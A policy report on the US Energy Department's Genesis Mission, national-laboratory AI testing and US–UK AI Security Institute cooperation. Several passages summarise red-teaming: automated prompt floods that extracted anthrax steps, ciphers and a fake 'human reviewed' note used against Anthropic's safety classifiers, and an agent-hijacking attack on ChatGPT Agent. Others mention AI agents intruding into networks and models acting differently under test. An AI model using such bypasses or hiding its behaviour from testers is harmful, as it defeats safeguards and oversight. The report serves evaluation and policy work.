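The order does not require anyone to test AI models for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Its "Evaluation and Reporting" section covers the program's progress. DOE must report to the president each year on matters such as the platform's capabilities, scientific results and partnerships with companies, but it does not have to report security breaches or AI failures. This is a notable omission for a program whose subjects include biotechnology and nuclear energy. In *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific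 Discovery*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the program to direct significant federal money into technologies with both economic and defense uses.

DOE's contract templates go much further. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains model contracts for projects that win money in the Genesis competition. They are separate from the 24 memoranda. One of them, a data use agreement between a laboratory and an outside participant, has these safety terms:

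| Subject | What the two parties must do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Write a responsible AI plan that follows NIST's risk framework |
| General testing | Assess bias, robustness, security, privacy risks and limits on performance |
| Dangerous capabilities | Red-team a model and assess its safety before release if it could help with pathogens, chemical weapons or attacks on infrastructure |
| Release of high-risk systems | Add usage restrictions and technical safeguards; the parties may also withhold the system |
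| Security | Give each user as little access as the work needs, and log it |
| Incidents | Promptly report security incidents to each other |
| Records | Keep logs that are good enough to reproduce results and support safety audits |

The template also prohibits scientists from putting protected results into a generative AI service unless the owner of the results approves and the service cannot train on them. In exchange for its work, the participant can get a permanent license to deploy the project's models in the United States.

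These terms are sensible, and the red-teaming clause covers misuse directly. But "the parties" do the red-teaming, so the people who built a model also decide whether it is safe to release, and they do not have to send the results to the NIST center or another laboratory. The clause also applies only before release or external use, so it could miss a model that the partners keep to themselves. The terms seem meant for models the project develops, so a company's existing commercial model would probably not need a new safety review just because a laboratory uses it.

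Another DOE template has a larger gap because it has no red-teaming clause. It is a version of the "bridge agreement", the contract between a laboratory and a participant, for projects that do not need a data use agreement. The parties to this version intend to publish everything they produce under an open-source license, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The template does require compliance with export controls, and it lets each side raise objections before the other publishes. Even so, a model that anyone can download faces fewer written safety requirements than one whose owners can restrict access, although nobody can recall it after release. DOE could add red-teaming to a particular project, and the parties may negotiate changes to the templates.

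DOE's main funding agreement includes wording that would require a project's model to demonstrate "interpretability, control, and robustness against adversarial attacks". This resembles the alignment and security research that the AI Action Plan recommended. The wording is in brackets, which suggests that negotiators can leave it out.

The funding agreement is for unclassified research, and the award does not give a company access to classified information. The agreement also says participants must not give entities from countries such as China or Russia access to unpublished project data, including models, without DOE's approval. For two years after a project, the same restriction applies to entities controlled by any foreign government, so UK AISI would presumably need DOE's written approval to test an unpublished Genesis model.

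### Money and staff

DOE and Congress have published several figures for AI-driven science. The amounts in the table overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

| Amount | Purpose | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million through 2026 | Work by laboratories and companies on AI models for science | 2025 budget law |
| More than $320 million, December 2025 | First large set of Genesis awards | 2025 budget law and other DOE funds |
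| $293.76 million, 2026 | Genesis competition | DOE, with participants sharing costs |
| More than $800 million, July 2026 | Computing, models, cloud services, expertise and some cash | Consortium members |
| No published total | AI safety research and model testing at the laboratories | DOE and other agencies |

The first figure comes from CSIS, the second from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), and the third from Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, a listing on a grants website.

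The $800 million is the hardest figure to interpret, because DOE does not say how much of it is cash. A company that pledges $10 million in credits for its model may value them at the retail price, even though serving the extra users costs the company less. The laboratories also might not use all the credits.

The closest published figure for safety is the NIST center's $10 million a year. The awards of December 2025 total $320 million, 32 times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the center belongs to another department and some Genesis projects may include safety research, such as work on making models robust. Even so, the laboratories probably spend far less than $320 million on AI safety.

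Staff numbers are even less informative. More than 1,000 scientists tried company models in a single session, while Pacific Northwest named two people when it joined the TRAINS Taskforce. Anthropic's engineering team for DOE and the group of laboratory staff who test models for weapons knowledge have no published size.

### Theft and intrusion

CSIS, a think tank, expects closer partnerships to attract spies. The United States has far more computing power than its rivals, so stealing an unreleased model could save a foreign developer a great deal of time and money. CSIS notes that FBI officials have warned of Chinese efforts to penetrate American AI companies, and that OpenAI has reported breaches by intruders seeking details of its model designs.

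Under the Genesis Mission, data will move among laboratories, companies, universities and cloud providers, some with weaker security than others, so an attacker does not have to break into a laboratory such as Los Alamos. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. The number of partners matters because an attacker needs only one weak point. If 41 outside partners each had an independent 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 56 percent (1 − 0.98⁴¹). The real figure could be much lower because many members of the consortium may never hold sensitive data, but a program can still become less secure as it grows, even if every new partner is fairly careful.

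CSIS's most unusual concern is escalation. A spy who only wants a company's model might enter a system close to nuclear weapons research, and American officials could think the spy was preparing an attack on the arsenal. They might then respond much more forcefully than they would to ordinary commercial spying. CSIS points out that this danger could also deter some attackers. But others may not know what kind of system they have entered, and so would not be deterred.

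The think tank recommends that Congress renew a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and that it treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more government help against attacks. It also recommends strict checks on who can join the American Science Cloud, the planned system for sharing laboratory data, and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories.

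The Genesis order partly meets the third recommendation by requiring vetting and common security standards. The contract templates add access logs, restrictions on foreign partners and approval of cloud services. These defenses are reasonable but depend on enforcement. The order sets no penalty for a company with poor security, although DOE can end a funded project if a participant breaks its terms.

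Vetting people also does little to stop a model from causing an intrusion itself, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. An AI agent with access to several laboratories' systems could do damage in more places than one confined to a single machine. Limited access rights and good logs would help here too, because they restrict and record what an account does, whether a person or a model is using it.

### Customer, partner and tester

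Los Alamos has three relationships with OpenAI. It runs the company's models on Venado, worked with OpenAI to study whether ChatGPT helps beginners in biology, and belongs to the group of laboratories that test models for national security risks. No public case appears to show a laboratory softening a result to please a company, but this could happen in several ways, and secrecy would make it hard to detect.

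Suppose a laboratory's chemists rely on a model called Tern, and the laboratory's testers find that Tern gives dangerous advice about nerve agents. The developer's easiest fix is to make Tern refuse more chemistry questions, which would slow down the chemists. The laboratory's managers would then have a reason to prefer a mild report, even if the company had not pressured them.

The company could also apply pressure by withdrawing free credits, engineers or early access to new models, and either side can end DOE's standard bridge agreement with 30 days' notice. DOE leads the testing for nuclear risks, but it has also promised that Genesis will double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, so it would not welcome bad news about its partners' models.

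Several things reduce the conflict. The laboratories get most of their money from Congress, so losing one AI partner would not threaten their survival, whereas losing a major client might threaten a private evaluator's. They can also choose among several developers, so they depend less on any one. Within DOE, the under secretary for science directs Genesis, while the NNSA has its own leadership. The laboratories also have good reasons, as customers, to look for some faults, because using an unreliable model to study the nuclear stockpile could lead to serious errors.

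This last point is persuasive for reliability but much less so for misuse. Both the laboratory and the public benefit from a model that makes fewer mistakes. A model that knows a lot of chemistry and rarely refuses a question also helps a laboratory's chemists, but it may be bad for the public.

The written rules on conflicts of interest mostly cover the companies. DOE's funding template requires the recipient to have a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose any conflict and agree with DOE on how to deal with it. The template defines an organizational conflict as one that affects the recipient's impartiality. A laboratory's impartiality depends on its operating contract and on the general rule that an FFRDC must be free of conflicts, but that rule does not cover how a laboratory should test a product it relies on.

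Close work with AI companies may help the laboratories test models well, because somebody who rarely uses these systems could write weak prompts, get harmless answers and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. OpenAI argues that progress comes from working "side-by-side with researchers" to learn where its models help and where they fail. The company has an interest in selling models to the laboratories, but independent evidence supports its point. The Los Alamos biology team learned of GPT-4o's imaginary red button only by trying the model, and the NNSA questioned Claude for a year before it wrote the indicators for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

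Working closely with AI companies also gives the laboratories access that they cannot demand, because a company is more likely to share an unreleased model with people it already knows. A laboratory that refused all partnerships to protect its independence might have no models to test.

Testers do need experience with the models and good relations with developers, but this does not mean that the same managers should be responsible for both using a model and judging it. A laboratory could let its testers practice on Venado but have them report to someone with no stake in the scientific projects. Moving a test to another weapons laboratory would help less than it might seem, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all share OpenAI's models on Venado.

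## How do the United States and the UK AI Security Institute work together?

The US government works with UK AISI mainly through the NIST center. In late 2024 the two bodies tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2025 they looked for weaknesses in the same companies' safeguards. This work depends on the companies' consent. It has also depended on the White House since September 2026, when it asked both companies to keep new models from the British until US agencies had reviewed them.

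### The British institute

UK AISI goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, that the pace of progress surprised even them. His government set up a taskforce on frontier AI and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which he announced at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its testers work within government, while most scientists at the US laboratories work for contractors.

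The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was set up to test advanced models, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

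The founding paper lists four subjects for testing: help with crime and weapons, harm to society (such as discrimination), the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and they gave it a team on criminal misuse. Four months later, the US center at NIST similarly lost its civil rights duties. But UK AISI kept working on loss of control, which the US center's mandate no longer mentions. For example, UK AISI studies whether models recognize that they are being tested and change their behavior.

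The institute had roughly 100 staff in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up far higher pay at AI companies. The Star reports £360 million of government money for the institute but gives no period. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports £240 million in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. These figures are compatible if the £240 million covers about three and a half years and the £360 million includes earlier funding.

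The UK AI Security Institute's best-known work is red-teaming. In one session that a reporter watched, four testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it listed the materials and gave step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The testers report such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and often tells them what it changed.

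UK AISI cannot require companies to provide a model, and companies do not tell it how they trained their best ones. UK AISI also keeps much of its own research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders don't know much about its testing, though they know more about it than about the NIST center's.

### The April 2024 memorandum

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, according to the UK government (2024). The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarizes its contents. The two institutes intended to:

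- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods, computer infrastructure and procedures
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- work together on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information about all their activities.

These were modest promises. Either institute could have tested a publicly accessible model alone, so the joint test would mainly show whether they could agree on a method. The promise of staff exchanges included no numbers or dates. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* made the plan sound firmer, describing institutes that would "work seamlessly with each other" and exchange expert staff.

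The most important condition is that the institutes may share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". These contracts include those with AI developers. If Anthropic lent an unreleased model to the NIST center under an agreement that covered only US officials, the center could not give British officials access. AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists shared access to models as part of the agreement, but that still requires the developer's consent. In practice, UK AISI signs its own agreements with companies, and each institute gets the model directly from the developer.

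The memorandum has lasted longer than the governments that signed it. In September 2025 Donald Trump and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, agreed a wider technology deal that endorsed the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI and again mentioned staff exchanges. The US suspended work on that deal three months later over trade disagreements. Testing continued because it depended on the institutes' own relationships with each other and with the companies.

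### Testing Claude and o1

By the end of 2024 the institutes had gone beyond the memorandum by testing two models before their release. For each model, they ran separate but complementary tests and published the results in a joint report. The report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November and the one on OpenAI's o1 in December, each a few weeks after the model's release.

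Both reports cover biology, hacking, and the models' skill at software and AI development, and the Claude report also covers safeguards. Neither covers nuclear weapons, where the US national laboratories have the most to offer.

The hacking tests used puzzles in which a model has to break into a system or crack a code. US AISI used 40 public puzzles. UK AISI used 47, sorted by difficulty, including 32 that it or its partners had developed privately. The table gives each model's success rate, followed by the highest rate among the other models in the same comparison.

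| Hacking test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, 40 public challenges | 32.5% (best other model 35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |

The o1 model came first by ten percentage points on the American test but trailed the best model by ten on the British one. A reader who saw only one institute's results would have misjudged how certain anyone could be about o1's performance.

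The disagreement has several possible causes. The British figure covers only one level of difficulty, and the two tests rewarded different skills. For instance, three of the American challenges that only o1 solved were about cryptography, which suits a model trained to reason at length. A model may also have seen public challenges during training.

Chance is another explanation. In the American test, o1 solved 18 challenges and the best other model solved 14. Since o1 solved every challenge that any other model did, the two differed on only four, all in o1's favor. If they were equally good, o1 would still come out ahead on all four one time in 16 (0.5⁴). The American result is therefore decent evidence that o1 was better at these puzzles, but it is not conclusive.

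US AISI asked Claude to improve small AI models and scored it on a scale from 0 percent (no improvement) to 100 percent (equal to the best that humans achieved). Claude averaged 57 percent, against 48 percent for the next best model. In biology, Claude did better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software, so testing it without such tools would have understated its abilities.

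Both institutes also got past the version of Claude's safeguards they tested. US AISI mostly succeeded with jailbreaks that were already public, while UK AISI used a mixture of public and private ones. The success of the public jailbreaks was probably the most useful finding for Anthropic, because anybody could have tried them.

### Looking for holes in safeguards

In 2025 the two institutes did more of this work. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This access makes an attack easier for the testers than for an ordinary criminal. But a determined attacker may eventually work out how a safeguard operates, and a company would rather learn of a weakness from a tester first.

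The companies published their own accounts that September. At OpenAI, the institutes worked on different problems. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a web browser and other software for its user. It found two security flaws, which OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit because of other protections. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

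UK AISI concentrated on the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and the company changed its safeguards in response.

Both institutes attacked the classifiers Anthropic uses to check Claude's conversations for dangerous content. Some attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers, and others inserted a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation. One method was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of its defenses instead of adding another patch.

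In 2025 the companies fixed particular faults, which is better evidence that the partnership improves safety than the 2024 reports of how two models scored. However, the companies chose which examples to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how many problems remain.

### The White House steps in

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it to the public. UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

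By September, this had changed. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that UK AISI had not received the next version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to US organizations. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald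 Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The American reasoning is understandable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in common software is dangerous to everyone who uses that software, and each extra copy or account is another thing for a spy to steal. But delay also harms the US, because UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its reports help American companies fix them. Under the review system that Trump ordered in June, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. If UK AISI had to wait until then, it would have much less time to find a fault before the public release.

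The White House soon reversed its decision. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI would again be able to test the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He had lobbied for the change. In The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under test but did not list them all, so it is unclear whether the institute received Mythos 5.1.

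Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. They counted from Politico's report of the request to The Telegraph's report of its withdrawal, so the interruption may have lasted longer. They conclude that Britain can no longer take its access for granted and that the institute should do more work that does not depend on that access. Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

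On 1 December UK AISI published results from its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. De Zoete had expected the test to last much longer.

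The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that customers get, so a real attack would be harder. But UK AISI describes its results as a minimum, because both models did original security research that it had not seen before and may be capable of more. OpenAI said the institute had tested a version of the model from before its release in mid-November. If the tests also took place before the release, at least one American company was sharing unreleased models with the institute within weeks of the reversal.

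### Do the national laboratories work with UK AISI?

UK AISI's documented contact with the US government is through the NIST center. The 2024 memorandum between the two countries sets up a partnership between "the two countries' Institutes" and gives the laboratories no role. The memorandum between DOE and Commerce, signed a few months later, makes Commerce responsible for putting DOE in touch with foreign governments on AI testing. UK AISI's account of the 2025 work on safeguards names CAISI, Anthropic and OpenAI as partners.

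Laboratory staff can still contribute indirectly, because members of the TRAINS Taskforce can take part in the center's tests (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). For example, a chemist at Livermore might help write a test that the center later shares with UK AISI. She would not need her own agreement with UK AISI, and its staff might never learn who wrote the questions.

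None of these documents is an agreement between a laboratory and UK AISI, but they do not rule one out. The DOE–Commerce memorandum leaves each department free to work with others. With DOE approval, a laboratory could also do paid work for a foreign government under the same kind of contract it uses for companies. Informal contact is easier, since scientists read each other's papers and meet at conferences. For example, the Los Alamos policy paper on rogue AI cites UK AISI's tests.

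The indirect route limits what UK AISI can learn. If Los Alamos found that a model gave worrying answers about nuclear weapons, NIST could tell UK AISI only what secrecy rules and the developer's contract allow. UK AISI could act on a general warning, but it could not check the result.

### Running the same test in two countries

Institutes can compare results only if they test in the same way, which shared software makes easier. UK AISI released its testing program, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the US.

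A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver controls how the model attempts them, including its instructions, its tools and how long it may keep trying. The scorer determines whether the model succeeded. For a hacking test, the dataset might describe a server with a secret password, the solver would give the model an isolated computer from which to attack the server, and the scorer would check whether the model had found the password.

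UK AISI can send this package to Washington, and the NIST center can run it on a model that it already has permission to use. The institutes don't have to transfer the model between countries, which avoids some of the legal trouble, but they still have to keep the questions out of training data. Sharing tests also saves work, because neither country can easily build every test alone if a test takes five months to build and a new model solves it in an afternoon.

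Two institutes that use the same software can still report very different results if they score them differently. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a hacking challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An institute that gives the model one attempt would report 30 percent. An institute that gives it ten attempts and counts any success would report about 97 percent, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰.

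Both figures are correct. The first better indicates how Sedge would do if defenders locked it out after one failure, while the second is closer to the situation of a patient criminal who can keep trying. The institutes have to agree on one figure, or publish both, before they can compare Sedge with another model.

Institutes can also score partial success differently. One of UK AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. If Sedge always got stuck after step 24, an institute that counted only completed attacks would give it zero, while one that counted steps would give it 75 percent. Counting steps gives better early warning, because the next model may need to improve only a little to finish the attack.

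The testers also have to agree on tools, time limits, the wording of instructions, and who judges answers that are too complicated to mark automatically. Any of these choices could determine whether a model seems to have crossed a danger threshold.

### Foreign visitors and nuclear secrets

A British tester who wants to work at a US national laboratory needs approval even for unclassified research. DOE's rules on foreign nationals cover visits, longer assignments and access to the laboratory's computers from abroad. Before she arrives, the laboratory has to record her identity, her planned work and the buildings and systems she will use, and it reviews the security risks. Britain is a close ally, so she would probably get approval more easily than a visitor from China, but the review might still take longer than the few weeks available to test a model before its release.

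Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. In 2026 the government temporarily blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such restrictions make the kind of staff exchange the 2024 memorandum proposed harder for work on the most capable models, where it would be most useful.

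The United States and the United Kingdom have had a general agreement on protecting each other's secrets since 1961, so American officials can share some classified findings with British officials who have the right clearance and need them. US law protects nuclear weapons information separately, as Restricted Data.

Britain has better access to that information than any other country because of the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, which Congress made possible by amending the Atomic Energy Act that year. The agreement lets the two governments exchange classified information for purposes such as defense planning, training people to use nuclear weapons or defend against them, assessing what potential enemies could do with such weapons, and developing military reactors. They can also share information about weapon design. Later amendments allow transfers of nuclear material and non-nuclear components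 of weapons. In 2024, the governments removed a requirement to renew part of the agreement every ten years.

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have worked under the agreement for decades with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains British warheads. This is direct cooperation between US laboratories and a British government body, but it concerns nuclear weapons, and the British partner is not UK AISI.

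It is doubtful whether the 1958 agreement would cover AI testing. US law allows the exchange of weapon design information when it is needed to improve the other country's ability to design, develop or make nuclear weapons. Checking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist does not obviously serve that purpose. The clause on the capabilities of potential enemies offers a stronger argument, since accurate information from a chatbot might make a hostile group more capable. The UK government's summary of the 2024 AI memorandum does not mention the 1958 agreement.

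Even if the agreement applied, UK AISI's testers would need clearances. British weapons scientists could do the work instead, using either American information or what Britain knows from its own weapons program. According to The Star, UK AISI mainly studies cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, so it may have little need for nuclear secrets in most of its work.

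### The international network

In November 2024 the US launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco with similar bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The US was the network's first chair.

In a trial for the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, how it answered questions in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. This looks like the joint test on a publicly accessible model that the US and the UK had promised in April.

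The institutes learned more from the trial about testing than about Llama. Small differences in method changed the results, as did techniques for making a model run faster or more cheaply. The effect of these techniques is consistent with Livermore's study of compressed models. Two institutes may think they are testing the same model when one is using a slightly degraded copy.

Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025 that tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers had another AI model judge the answers and compared its judgments with those of human speakers. The judgments differed often enough that the institutes recommended keeping people involved. A country that relied on automatic scoring in a language its staff did not speak could easily miss these differences.

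A third exercise that year tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. The testers found that they had to read the step-by-step record of what an agent did as well as its final score. An agent can fail a harmful task because it refused, which is reassuring, but also because it was incompetent or a tool broke.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "Safety" from the name as the American and British institutes had already done with theirs. The UK became coordinator, and the US remained a member but no longer led the group. The US can still compare methods there, but the NIST center's mandate also includes opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. Those aims could conflict if another member wanted to make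 a shared test a legal requirement.

Britain has used its position to build ties with other countries. In April 2026, its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She also planned to publish advice on good testing practice when the institutes met in July, and said none of this would weaken the relationship with the US.

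### What Britain has agreed with other countries

Narayan signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a partnership between UK AISI and the new Australian institute. Canada renewed an older partnership with the UK in October, and The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) gives the details. The table uses the governments' summaries to compare both partnerships with the 2024 US agreement.

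| Subject | United States, April 2024 | Australia, May 2026 | Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | At least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | Joint advice on good practice | Explore coordinated tests |
| Information | All the institutes' activities, within laws and contracts | AI capabilities and research findings | Regular exchanges, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
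| Staff exchanges | To explore | Possible | To explore |
| Standards | Work with other governments on international standards | International best practice | Standards that work in both countries |

The three agreements are similar, and none of their summaries mentions a promise of access to a particular company's model. Britain could not promise that, because the companies decide who gets access. Australia can learn from UK AISI how to test a model and what UK AISI found, but it would have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI for access to the model.

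The German agreement is also mostly about research. In a joint statement published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the two governments agree to stay in close contact, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, stressed that the cooperation is consistent with Germany's EU membership and with the powers of the EU's AI Office. The EU, unlike Britain, has a law that lets its officials evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. Germany might therefore learn testing methods from Britain but rely on the EU to demand access to models.

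Germany's institute started work only in August 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. Two existing agencies form its core. The federal cybersecurity office deals with attacks on AI systems and misuse of them, and the Federal Network Agency deals with unintended failures, such as a medical system that overlooks a tumor. UK AISI will sometimes have to work with both agencies, because an AI agent that breaks into a company's network during a test, as American models did in 2026, is both a security problem and an unintended failure.

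Canada's agreement is the only one of the three in the table that names a channel for sensitive reports. That channel is the Five Eyes, a group made up of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have shared secrets since the early Cold War. UK AISI could use it to warn Canada about a model that is unusually good at hacking before the details are safe to publish. The US might share its findings this way too, but nuclear weapons information would still need separate authority under the Atomic Energy Act.

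## Should the national laboratories have a larger role in testing AI?

The NIST center, the government's main office for testing commercial AI models, is short of money and has no permanent director, while the laboratories have far more staff and computing power. Some members of Congress want companies to submit their models to DOE before release. Others would rather strengthen the NIST center, license private assessors or rely on the NSA. The laboratories are well suited to testing whether a model can provide dangerous information about weapons, but not to deciding which models companies may release.

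### How small is the NIST center?

CAISSI, as the center is now called, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including computers and office space, the budget would pay for 33 people. The staff have to negotiate with developers, write tests, run them on new models and examine Chinese models.

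Larger figures for NIST's AI work can also be correct, because NIST writes AI standards and pays for outside research in addition to running this testing center. Its $20 million investment with MITRE, for example, is twice the center's annual budget but does not pay for testing frontier models.

Since the last director resigned, the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its evaluations. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, even though the center tests its models. A competent tester finds faults that OpenAI would want to fix, and one office may be easier to deal with than several.

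The halt in publication matters because nobody has settled how to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on the subject, told the Associated Press that if an agent were asked to book a flight, older methods would check only whether it had booked the right one. An agent could pass such a test despite making a serious mistake, such as sending the traveler's passport details to the wrong website. While the center isn't publishing, other testers cannot copy any better method it has found.

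Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that the laboratories employ people who can legally read a nuclear weapon design, which few private evaluators do.

### Bills that would give DOE the job

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the most ambitious proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in the autumn of 2025. It would create an evaluation program in DOE and require developers of advanced models to take part. Developers could not deploy a model until they had shown that it complied with the program, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. DOE could demand the model's code, weights and training data.

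The program would study "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, "scheming behavior" (roughly, a model that deceives people in pursuit of its own aims), attacks on infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market. The laboratories know a lot about infrastructure but have no special expertise in wages or civil rights, so DOE would have to find much of that expertise elsewhere.

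The bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would give DOE 90 days from enactment to start testing, some of it classified. That seems optimistic, since the NNSA questioned Claude for a year before writing a list of warning signs for nuclear conversations alone.

The bill covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Researchers commonly estimate the number of operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and would have to go through the program. One with 400 billion parameters and the same data would need 0.96 × 10²⁶ and would not, though the two might be almost equally dangerous. A developer could also train a smaller model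 on a larger one's answers and give it many of the larger one's abilities. The energy secretary could propose a better definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

The ATOMIC Act is much narrower. Announced in July 2026 by Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, it would have the laboratories test AI systems for nuclear risks before public release. Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating such risks. Her bill would formalize a team to do it. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), the testers would look for models that reveal sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. They would also help write plans for containing such a model.

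This bill suits the laboratories better, because private firms cannot test AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge on their own. It would also give DOE's lead role in that testing a firmer basis than its nonbinding agreement with Commerce.

### Hazard levels and outside assessors

Other proposals would use government scientists to set standards or check other people's tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy outline from November 2026, would have the laboratories, NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI models, each with required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

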